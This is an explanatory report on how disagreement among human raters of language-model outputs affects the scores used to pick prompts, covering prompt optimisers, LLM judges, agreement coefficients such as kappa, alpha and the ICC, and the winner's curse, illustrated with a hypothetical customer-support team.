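# Disagreement among human raters of language-model outputs, and its effect on the scores used to choose prompts

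## How human ratings come to choose a prompt

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it writes a reply. In a finished product, the user types part of it and the developers supply the rest: a description of the task, a role for the model to play, and sometimes a few worked examples. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, write this as a sum, P(x) = I + E + x, where I is the instructions, E the examples and x the user's query. Developers can change I and E without retraining the model, and prompt optimisation is the search for wordings of them that give better results. For open-ended work such as answering customers or summarising a meeting, the measure of "better" is usually ultimately based on the judgments of human raters who read the outputs, and these raters often disagree.

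### Why the wording matters

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software picks one. The prompt is part of that text, so rewording it shifts the probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small shift can change which one is picked, and the model then computes all later probabilities from different text. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and explains the effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates how much a function's output changes when its input changes slightly.

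Small changes to a prompt can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2-L model answer the same school maths problems with different instructions in front of them. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% correct answers, a longer phrasing of the same advice gave 58.8%, and "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" gave 80.2%. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between worked examples moved accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 76 points between two formats with the same meaning.

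These are extremes, and part of the effect comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring methods, such as answer matching that marks a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected. A human rater would have passed many of those answers. A team that relies on human ratings should therefore probably expect smaller gaps between sensible prompts than the headline figures, and disagreement among raters can hide small gaps more easily than large ones.

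Rerunning the model does not always make the gaps go away either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two similar requests for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same table. For some models the two lists nearly coincided and for others they barely overlapped, even where each wording gave a very stable list across repeated runs. (The wordings did differ slightly in emphasis, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

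### The selection loop

Most prompt optimisation, by hand or by program, follows a loop that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, set out in general form. Propose a prompt, run it on a batch of test inputs, average the scores of the outputs, use that average to guide the next proposal, and at the end return the best prompt found. With n test inputs, and m(p, i) for the score of prompt p's output on input i, the loop looks for the p that maximises

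score(p) = (1/n) × [m(p, 1) + m(p, 2) + … + m(p, n)].

In one of their set-ups, Sadjoli and colleagues replaced an instruction with a new one only if the new one scored higher on the first 100 examples of a validation set.

Three programs for running this loop are often mentioned. OPRO, from Yang and colleagues, shows a language model the earlier prompts with their scores and asks it to write new ones that score higher. MIPROv2, part of the programming library DSPy, drafts candidate instructions and worked examples, then uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for deciding what to try next, to find the combination that scores best. GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), has a language model diagnose problems from records of earlier runs and rewrite the prompt, and it keeps a rewrite that scores higher than the original on a small batch. Both MIPROv2 and GEPA return the prompt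 with the highest average on a validation set. In all three, either a person or a program can supply the score m, and the arithmetic is the same.

The rest of this report uses a made-up example. A company's support team uses a model to draft answers to customers. The team has written 16 versions of the prompt and collected 100 real customer questions, so it has 1,600 answers to judge. An item is a question paired with one answer to it. A rater marks each item pass or fail using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For example, the rubric might require the answer to give the correct policy and tell the customer what to do next. A prompt's score is its number of passes out of 100, and the team keeps the prompt with the highest score.

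The 1,600 rated items are the selection set, because their scores decide which prompt is chosen. A careful team would also keep back a held-out set of questions, ideally rated by people who played no part in the choice. Ratings of the held-out set give a fairer estimate of how good the winning prompt is, because the highest of 16 uncertain scores tends to be inflated by luck (the winner's curse). If the top prompt has 84 passes and the runner-up 82, two verdicts that change by chance can produce a tie, and three can reverse the order.

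### Three ways in for human judgement

In the simplest arrangement, people rate the outputs themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EvalLM*, interviewed eight prompt designers from universities and companies, and all eight worked this way. They judged outputs by hand because their criteria were subjective or specific to the task, and because hiring raters during development would have been too expensive and slow. The work was tiring, so they tested each revision on one to three inputs, usually with only one rater. Four of them looked only at the criteria they thought most important.

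Commercial tools also use this kind of feedback. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* required at least three rows of data, each with a human annotation or an automatic grader's result, and OpenAI advised adding a Good/Bad rating and a detailed written critique. OpenAI scheduled this version to shut down on 30 November 2026 and refers users of its evaluation platform to another tool, Promptfoo. Google Cloud's *Few-shot prompt optimizer* takes a list of rubric criteria for each output, each marked true or false. Raters can also choose the better of two outputs, and some optimisers use only these preferences.

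Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can use human graders' explanations of their scores when it rewrites a prompt. When it does, a single rater's taste can affect both which prompts GEPA writes and which it keeps.

People can also judge beforehand by labelling a dataset. In the study by Sadjoli and colleagues, one of SAP's internal datasets labels each query to a digital assistant as one of three request types, and a program can check any prompt's output against the label. The labelling takes the same work whether the team tests 16 prompts or 16,000. But any disagreement between labellers happens before the first prompt runs, and the loop cannot detect it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They describe a common practice of treating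 the majority's label as the truth. Several interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous but still needed a single label for the next stage of work. In the support team's case, suppose two of three labellers decide that a question falls under the refund policy and the third says exchange. Every prompt that leads the model to offer an exchange then loses a point, and the score sheet doesn't show that the labellers disagreed.

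In the remaining arrangement, a language model replaces the human rater. *PROPEL* (Mayilvaghanan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025) uses one model to write responses, a second to score them from 1 to 5 with comments, and a third to rewrite the prompt using those scores and comments. An LLM judge of this kind is cheap and fast, and people are involved only when someone wants to check how good its scores are.

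OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends checking the judge against a human expert's pass/fail labels. About 20% of the labelled cases supply examples for the judge's own prompt, 40% are used to tune it, and the last 40% are held back for one final test. The guide recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately on the outputs the expert failed and those the expert passed, because if 95% of outputs pass, a judge that always answers "pass" is 95% accurate but never finds a failure.

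This procedure measures agreement with one expert. It doesn't test whether a second expert would have given the same labels, and that check is easy to skip. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, the manual for a widely available toolkit, recommends feedback from several experts, but its sample code for testing a judge uses only the first human rating it finds on each record. The manual requires at least ten rated examples to tune a judge and offers GEPA as one tuning method. Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)* also offers GEPA, to improve the working prompt against evaluation metrics. A team could therefore tune a judge on ten ratings from one colleague, then use the judge's scores to tune its working prompt over thousands of outputs that nobody has read. If the colleague rated leniently or favored bullet points, the judge may well do the same.

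### Why two raters disagree

Two raters on the support team may disagree about whether an answer passes, perhaps because one of them was tired and missed a sentence. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees blamed many mistakes on fatigue, or on shortcuts such as going by keywords instead of reading. A rater who has made such a mistake will usually change the verdict on a second look. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Inattention can't explain all of this, since a careful person may waver over a borderline case.

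Raters may also disagree because the criteria are unclear. For example, a rubric may say the answer must tell the customer what to do next, and raters may disagree about whether a link to a tracking page, with no explanation, meets that requirement. Harvey and colleagues call this ambiguity, and they separate it from impossibility, where the item itself lacks the information needed to judge it (the customer wrote only "it doesn't work"). A better rubric can fix ambiguity. Criteria can also change during the work. The designers in Kim and colleagues' study added new criteria as they noticed unexpected flaws, so the twelfth prompt may be judged by a different standard than the third.

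Two raters can also look for the same things but differ in severity, a general tendency to score low or high. Xu and Jurgens cite work that links leniency to personality traits such as agreeableness. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels. After adjustment for the items each person saw, raters ranged from restrictive (few labels per text) to expansive (many), and the differences recurred from item to item. The study cautions against calling this a stable personality trait, and labeling emotions is a different task from passing or failing an answer. Its practical point still applies, which is that a team can no longer see the pattern once it discards the record of who gave which rating.

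Finally, the raters may want different things, even when both have read carefully and understand the rubric. One thinks a support answer should open with an apology, while the other finds apologies insincere and wants the solution in the first line. The team can rule that apologies count, which may settle the ratings but will not change what either rater, or either kind of customer, prefers.

Of these, only the slip is clearly the rater's error. Unclear criteria are a fault in the rubric. Severity is an error only where the rubric or a set of agreed examples specifies how strict to be. A difference in values is an error only if the rater had agreed to apply someone else's standard and did not. The distinction can affect whether raters are paid. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators,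 although low agreement on that scale was more likely due to a badly specified task.

*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, gives unusually direct evidence of how common each kind of disagreement is, because its annotators went back and explained their disagreements. They had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, usually because they had read the comment differently. People may be generous when they explain a disagreement with a colleague, and these annotators were labelling comments, not rating outputs to choose a prompt. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that disagreement is mostly carelessness.

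An easier check is to have the same rater judge the same item twice, some time apart. Most slips should not recur, but judgments that reflect the rater's values should. Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

Disagreements from different sources affect the 16 scores differently. If raters have a 5% chance of flipping each verdict by mistake, a prompt that deserves 90 passes will get 86 on average, and one that deserves 80 will get 77. The gap shrinks from ten to nine and the expected order stays the same, though chance can still swap two prompts that were close. A severe rater who judges all 16 prompts lowers every score but may barely change the order. If the team instead divides the prompts among its raters, a prompt may win because it went to the most lenient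 one.

Differences in raters' values can also change which prompt is chosen. Suppose the apologetic prompt gets 88 passes from the rater who likes apologies and 78 from the one who does not, while the brisk prompt gets 79 and 90. The brisk prompt wins on average, 84.5 to 83. If a third rater scores exactly like the first, the apologetic prompt wins by two points, so the choice depends on who is on the panel even though no one has made a mistake.

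A team that uses scores to choose a prompt needs to know when disagreement among raters only makes a score less precise, when it changes which prompt scores highest, and when the highest-scoring prompt suits one rater but not the others.

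## What reliability statistics measure and what they leave out

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent raters give the same judgements of the same items. A dozen or so statistics are meant to measure it. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, warns that the label for one dataset can range from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient. Most of these statistics come from psychology, medicine and the study of news and other texts, and none were designed with choosing between prompts in mind.

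### Agreement with and without chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose raters A and B on the support team each judge 100 answers from an early version of the prompt and 100 from a later, better version.

| Verdicts | Early prompt | Late prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 80 |
| Both fail | 40 | 5 |
| Only A passes | 10 | 10 |
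| Only B passes | 5 | 5 |

The raters agree on 85% of the answers to each prompt. This number is easy to understand, but it can be high even if neither rater reads the answers, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It suits two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories, and its formula is

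κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall pass rate but handed out the passes at random. For the early prompt, A passes 55 answers and B passes 50. Chance agreement is therefore 0.55 × 0.50 for passes plus 0.45 × 0.50 for fails, which makes 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. For the late prompt, A passes 90 and B passes 85. Chance agreement rises to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. (A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.)

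With only 100 answers, these values are also quite uncertain. The usual large-sample formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.56 to 0.84 for the early prompt and 0.06 to 0.58 for the late one. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, recommends reporting such intervals because a single figure looks more precise than it is.

### What a rising pass rate does to kappa

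The raters disagreed on 15 answers both times, yet kappa fell by more than half because of the pass rate. When almost every answer passes, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements eliminate most of the possible agreement above chance. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, and Cicchetti and Feinstein described it in 1990 as a paradox of high agreement with low kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites an example from real data with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

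Prompt optimisation tends to lower kappa because it aims to raise the pass rate. Suppose two raters each independently misjudge 8% of answers, whichever prompt the answers come from. They will agree on about 85% of answers, whatever share deserves to pass. But kappa will be 0.71 if half of the answers deserve to pass, 0.46 if 90% do, and 0.31 if 95% do. A manager who tracks kappa from round to round could easily conclude that the raters had become careless, when their error rate had stayed the same and the prompt had improved.

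Still, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers should fail. For the late prompt, A failed 10 answers and B failed 15, but they failed only five of the same ones. Specific agreement, which *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* uses alongside kappa, measures agreement separately for each verdict. For fails, it is twice the number of shared fails divided by the total number of fails the two raters gave, so (2 × 5) / (10 + 15) = 40%. For passes, it is 91%. For the early prompt, it is 84% for fails and 86% for passes. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern with language models as raters. On one rare label, the models agreed on most answers because nearly every verdict was "false", but they disagreed about which answers deserved the label.

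This matters for choosing a prompt because two good prompts may differ by only a few failures. If the raters cannot agree on which answers fail, the team has weak evidence for preferring one prompt to the other. The low kappa is a good reason to suspect this problem, but it is not evidence that the raters have got worse.

Some researchers replace kappa when the verdicts are lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for this reason and reports two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For pass/fail verdicts, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, so it equals 0.70 for both prompts and adds nothing to percent agreement. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.70 for the early prompt and 0.81 for the late one. Neither solves the problem, because both can be high when raters agree only by chance. If two raters each pass a random 95% of answers without reading them, kappa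 will be about 0, as it should be, but PABAK will be 0.81 and AC1 about 0.90. The four counts in the table are more informative than any of these coefficients and take up hardly any more space.

### Scales with several points and panels with several raters

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a scale from 1 to 5 that makes little sense, because a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

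κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij).

In this formula, o_ij is the share of items to which A gave score i and B gave score j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that pair of scores. Linear weights use the distance between the scores. Quadratic weights use the distance squared, so a four-point gap gets sixteen times the penalty of a one-point gap. Quadratic weights often give a higher kappa, since most disagreements are small. For example, *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy* reports a kappa of 0.69 with linear weights and 0.83 with quadratic weights for two experts who scored exercise plans written by ChatGPT.

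Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. It suits unordered categories and needs the same number of raters for each item, though they don't have to be the same people. For each item it uses the share of rater pairs who agree,

P_i = Σ n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (n (n − 1)),

where n is the number of raters and n_ij is the number who put item i in category j. If two of three raters pass an answer and the third fails it, one pair out of three agrees and P_i is 1/3. The coefficient then has the same form as Cohen's, (P̄ − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P̄ as the average of these shares over all items. The chance term P_e is the sum of the squared category shares across all the ratings together.

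Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the group. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale, and missing ratings, which makes it convenient when team members rate only the items they have time for. The user chooses a difference function that sets how much each disagreement counts. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores with equal steps between them, a mismatch counts as the squared difference. With two raters and pass/fail verdicts, the formula reduces to 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_pass × n_fail), where n is the total number of verdicts, n_pass and n_fail are the numbers of pass and fail verdicts, and d is the number of disputed items. For the late prompt, this is 1 − 199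 × 15 / (175 × 25), or about 0.32 again.

The choice of difference function can change alpha considerably. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers rate 12 units on a scale from 1 to 5, with seven ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps. A team should decide what kind of scale it has before computing alpha, or it will be tempted to keep the highest value.

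James describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters, unordered categories and no missing data. The two are usually close, but they can differ when one rater is more severe. Suppose two raters both pass 30 answers, both fail 30, and disagree on the other 40. If each rater passes 20 of the disputed answers, both coefficients are about 0.20. If one rater passes all 40, alpha stays at 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31, because the difference in pass rates lowers the agreement expected by chance. It is odd for a measure of agreement to rise when one rater is consistently more lenient, so alpha is probably the better choice for a team worried about severity.

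### Rater severity and the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It starts by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + remainder.

The item effect is how good this answer is compared with the others. The rater effect is severity. The remainder covers everything else, including slips and a rater's particular reaction to a particular answer. Each part has a variance across the data, and the ICC is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. It has two main forms, which differ in whether severity counts as error:

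Agreement: ICC(A,1) = σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_rater + σ²_rest)

Consistency: ICC(C,1) = σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_rest)

Suppose rater A scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and rater B scores the same answers 2, 3 and 4. B is always one point lower, but both raters put the answers in the same order with the same spacing. The consistency ICC is 1 and the agreement ICC is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a clear difference between them suggests that some raters score systematically higher than others.

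Which form is appropriate depends on what the team will do with the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* distinguishes between ranking items and applying a cutoff. If researchers only want to rank items by average rating and take the top ones, differences in severity may have little effect as long as consistency is high. If they want every item above a fixed score, they need agreement. A support team that picks the best of 16 prompts is ranking them. If it also requires an average of at least 4 out of 5 before a prompt goes live, severity matters, because a strict panel could block a prompt that a lenient panel would approve.

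Consistency is enough for ranking only if the same raters score everything. Otherwise, as ten Hove and colleagues show, part of the rater variance enters the ranking error, and that part grows as the overlap between raters shrinks. With no overlap, the consistency and agreement forms are equal. So if the team gives each prompt to a different rater, differences in rater severity count in full against the reliability of the ranking.

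Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to name the one they used. Some forms treat the raters as the only people whose opinions matter ("fixed" raters), and others treat them as a sample from a larger group. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that the sample view is nearly always right. The support team presumably wants a prompt that suits its customers in general, so its panel is also a sample, though probably not a very random one.

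### Averaging several raters, and asking one rater twice

A single rater may be unreliable while the average of several is fairly reliable, because independent errors partly cancel. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

R_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters' scores as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.30 and five raters, this is 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. Reaching 0.80 would take ten raters. The formula follows from the consistency ICC, because averaging over k raters does not change the item variance and divides the remaining variance by k. A team should report the figure that matches its procedure. If it trains its raters in groups of five but then has one person rate each live output, the relevant reliability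 is 0.30, not 0.68.

The Spearman-Brown formula is valid only if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose all the raters prefer long answers, and that 0.20 of the single-rater reliability of 0.30 comes from the quality of the answers and 0.10 from their length. The mean of five raters still has a reliability of 0.68, but quality accounts for only 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45%, of the variation in the mean scores. Adding raters with the same preference raises that share to two-thirds at most, even though the reliability given by the formula approaches 1. Raters who discuss each answer before scoring it cause a similar problem, because one rater's mistake can spread to the others.

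Having one rater judge the same items twice measures intra-rater reliability. The same coefficients apply, with the two rounds treated as two raters. In *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, coders labelled 30 videos twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers computed kappa between the rounds to check for observer drift, in which people apply a standard less accurately as their training fades. If a team rates its prompts in the order it wrote them and the raters' standards slip, the later prompts will get inflated scores. The gap between rounds should be long enough for raters to forget their first verdicts, or memory will make them look more consistent than they are.

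Comparing within-rater and between-rater reliability gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from noise and how much from raters' steady preferences. Suppose a rater's scores correlate 0.80 with the same rater's second scores and 0.50 with another rater's. Ignoring differences in how severe raters are, roughly half of the variation is shared between raters, 30% comes from each rater's steady preferences, and 20% is noise. Better working conditions might reduce the noise but would do little to change the preferences.

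### Where the cut-offs come from

Most reports that give a coefficient also label it, and most of the labels come from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. They called kappas up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These boundaries were a matter of opinion, and they gave no evidence for them. Krippendorff's limits for alpha come from his textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. According to *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.67 (0.667 in the original) up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These limits describe good practice in social science, where the data often support a published claim, and the right minimum depends on how serious a mistake would be.

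Other researchers have set different cutoffs. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh thought it misleading to call a kappa of 0.61 substantial, since a clinical laboratory could not tolerate 40% errors, and labelled the range from 0.60 to 0.79 moderate. As presented there, the objection confuses kappa with percent agreement. If each rater's verdicts split evenly between two options, a kappa of 0.61 means that the raters agree on about 80% of items, not 61%. Cutoffs for the ICC also vary. A value of 0.80 is excellent on the scale in *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* but good on the one in *High-Frequency Ultrasound in Diagnosis and Treatment of Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer*.

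No single cut-off could work for every task, because the coefficients depend on more than the raters' skill. On Landis and Koch's scale, the two raters who each misjudge 8% of answers would have substantial agreement when half of the answers deserve to pass, but only fair agreement when 95% do. The number of categories matters too. If two raters are each right 85% of the time and use all the categories equally often, kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.66 with five. James cites a proposal to drop universal cut-offs and compare a study's agreement with that of a replication. More modestly, *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) fixes 0.70 in advance as a benchmark for interpretation, not as a universal threshold.

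### Agreement about items and agreement about prompts

For a team choosing a prompt, the main limit of all these coefficients is that they usually describe agreement about single items, not whether the ratings put the prompts in the right order. Here are two raters' verdicts on 100 answers from each of two prompts.

| Verdicts | Prompt X | Prompt Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 80 |
| Only A passes | 8 | 0 |
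| Only B passes | 0 | 8 |
| Both fail | 12 | 12 |

Across the 200 answers, the raters agree 92% of the time and kappa is 0.70, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. But A scores X at 88 and Y at 80, while B scores X at 80 and Y at 88, so they pick different winners. If the answers that each rater scored higher than the other did had been split evenly between the prompts, kappa would still be 0.70, but each rater would score the two prompts equally. Kappa is the same in both cases because its calculation doesn't include which prompt produced each answer.

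Low agreement can also be harmless. Suppose that 90% of one prompt's answers and 70% of another's deserve to pass, and that each rater gets a quarter of verdicts wrong at random. The raters will agree on only about 63% of answers, with a kappa of 0.18, which is low by any of the usual standards. But the better prompt will score about 70% and the other about 60%, and with 1,000 questions for each prompt, chance will almost never reverse their order. Whether real ratings behave like this depends on how much of the disagreement is random. Resampling studies have found some stable rankings despite low agreement on individual answers.

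A team can avoid the problem by computing reliability for prompts instead of items. As ten Hove and colleagues note, an ICC can use any object that the ratings are supposed to tell apart. If k raters all judge the answers of every prompt to the same n questions, the reliability of the ranking is

σ²_prompt / (σ²_prompt + σ²_prompt×rater / k + σ²_prompt×question / n + σ²_rest / (kn)).

Neither rater severity nor the general difficulty of the questions appears, because each moves every prompt's score by the same amount. The term σ²_prompt×rater represents rater-specific preference, the tendency of some raters to favor some prompts. It is large for prompts X and Y. It is divided only by k, so adding questions does not reduce it, and a team with one rater and 10,000 questions may measure that rater's taste very precisely. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis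 to language models used as raters, and separates error that reorders the responses from error that only shifts all their scores up or down.

Even a perfectly reliable ranking can be wrong. If every rater on the support team passes fluent answers that quote last year's refund policy, all the coefficients in this section could be high, and the prompt that produces the most fluent mistakes could win. Reliability is whether the ratings would come out the same again, while validity is whether they measure what the team cares about, such as whether customers get the right answer. An LLM judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly reliable but useless for comparing them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that almost always repeated their own verdicts (a test-retest reliability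 above 0.95) but strongly favoured one position when comparing two answers.

Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a rating and any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.30, they can correlate at most 0.55 with, say, whether the customer's problem was solved, and the mean of five such raters' scores can correlate at most 0.83. The actual correlation may be lower. To estimate it, the team needs evidence from outside the panel, for instance by checking a sample of passed answers against the current policy or counting how many customers had to write in again.

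## How choosing the top-scoring prompt magnifies rating error

A reliability coefficient describes the scores of all 16 prompts together, but the support team acts only on the highest. The prompt with that score is probably better than average, but chance probably raised its score too, and if one person did all the rating, the prompt probably suits that person's taste. With a few assumptions, the team can work out how much of the prompt's lead comes from quality, chance and the rater's taste.

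### The parts of a rating

Generalisability theory, a branch of test statistics, splits a score into one part for each thing that can move it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the version for people who sit a test with several tasks and several markers. With prompts in place of people and questions in place of tasks, it becomes

rating = overall mean + prompt + question + rater + (prompt × question) + (prompt × rater) + (question × rater) + remainder.

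If the same raters judge answers to the same questions from every prompt, the rater and question terms cancel, as they did in the reliability formula for prompts. The prompt term is the quality the team wants to measure, and the prompt × rater term is individual raters' preferences for particular prompts. The prompt × question term and the remainder act as noise. For example, a prompt may happen to do well on the chosen questions, or a rater may miss a sentence.

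Suppose one strict rater judges 100 answers from each of two prompts.

| Points out of 100 | Prompt G | Prompt H |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80 | 82 |
| Rater's severity | −6 | −6 |
| Rater's preference | +3 | −2 |
| Noise | +2 | −1 |
| Score | 79 | 73 |

H is the better prompt by two points and loses by six, and severity plays no part in this.

Averaging N independent ratings divides the variance of the noise by N, so halving its standard deviation takes four times as many ratings. Preference, as before, shrinks only with more raters. With k raters and N ratings per prompt in total, the scores of the 16 prompts vary by

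observed variance = quality variance + preference variance / k + noise variance / N.

A rater's personal preferences count as error here because the support team's raters stand in for thousands of customers. A company that writes answers for one client could reasonably treat that client's taste as the standard. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same exception for language models used as raters, counting a model's consistent preferences as part of the true score if only that model's opinion matters.

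### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose all 16 prompts were equally good. Their scores would still differ, and one would still come top. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the highest of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.85 for three prompts, 1.03 for four and about 2.51 for 100. So, if the "lead" is the winner's score minus the average score of all 16 prompts,

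expected observed lead = 1.77 × standard deviation of observed scores.

This holds whether or not the prompts really differ. To find how much of the lead is real, take any prompt that scored y points above average. High quality or a lucky error could have put it there, and if the two are independent and normal, each accounts on average for a part of y in proportion to its variance. The prompt's expected true advantage is therefore y × (quality variance / observed variance). The same fraction applies to every prompt, including the winner, because the team chose it by looking only at the scores. That gives

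expected true lead = observed lead × (quality variance / observed variance).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proves a version of this for prompts that a language model rewrites. Hu and Tang point out that the result is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

For the support team, assume that true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points across the 16 prompts, that a rater's preference also has one of 3 points, and that the noise in a single rating has one of 40. The 3s are invented. The 40 is the standard deviation of one pass/fail verdict when 80% of answers pass. It is probably somewhat high for a team that gives every prompt the same questions, since hard questions then hurt all the prompts together. (Hu and Tang's figures for automatic scoring imply roughly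 11 to 35 points per item, but their scorer never got tired.)

With one rater and 100 ratings per prompt, the observed variance is 9 + 9 + 1,600/100 = 34, so the standard deviation is 5.8. The expected observed lead is 10.3 points, of which only 9/34, or 2.7 points, is real. The same calculation for two larger rating efforts gives the other rows of this table.

| Ratings per prompt | Observed lead | Due to quality | Due to raters' preferences | Due to noise |
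|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 100 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| One rater, 1,000 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Five raters, 500 in all | 6.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

(The parts do not always add up exactly, because of rounding.)

The top-scoring prompt's observed lead shrinks as measurement improves, which a team could easily mistake for bad news. Perfect measurement would give a lead of 1.77 × 3 = 5.3 points, all of it real. Five raters come closer to this than one rater does with twice as many ratings. With unlimited ratings from one rater, the true lead would level off at about 3.8 points, and that rater's personal taste would add another 3.8 to the observed lead. With 100 ratings per prompt, dividing them among five people instead of giving them all to one raises the expected true lead from 2.7 to 3.1 points.

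These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent, but they aren't if all five raters judge the same 100 answers, because any answer that is better or worse than usual by chance affects all their ratings. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from the answers and half from the raters' mistakes. The true lead then falls from 4.3 to 3.5 points, because averaging five ratings reduces the raters' errors but not the chance variation in the answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution* cites a similar finding from tests of people, whose scores depended so heavily on which tasks they were given that a reliable score required many tasks. It is better to have each rater judge different questions, with a small overlap to measure agreement, as long as every rater covers all 16 prompts.

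The other way is to give each prompt to a different rater, so severity no longer cancels. If we assume severity has a standard deviation of 5 points (the next section reports measured values), the variance with one rater and 100 ratings per prompt rises from 34 to 59. The observed lead grows to 13.6 points and the true lead shrinks to 2.1.

Trying more prompts makes the top score less trustworthy but does not make the choice worse. If a team tries 100 prompts instead of 16, still with one rater and 100 ratings for each prompt, the expected observed lead rises from 10.3 to 14.6 points and the expected true lead rises from 2.7 to 3.9. About 1 point of the increase in the observed lead is therefore real improvement, and about 3 points are rating error.

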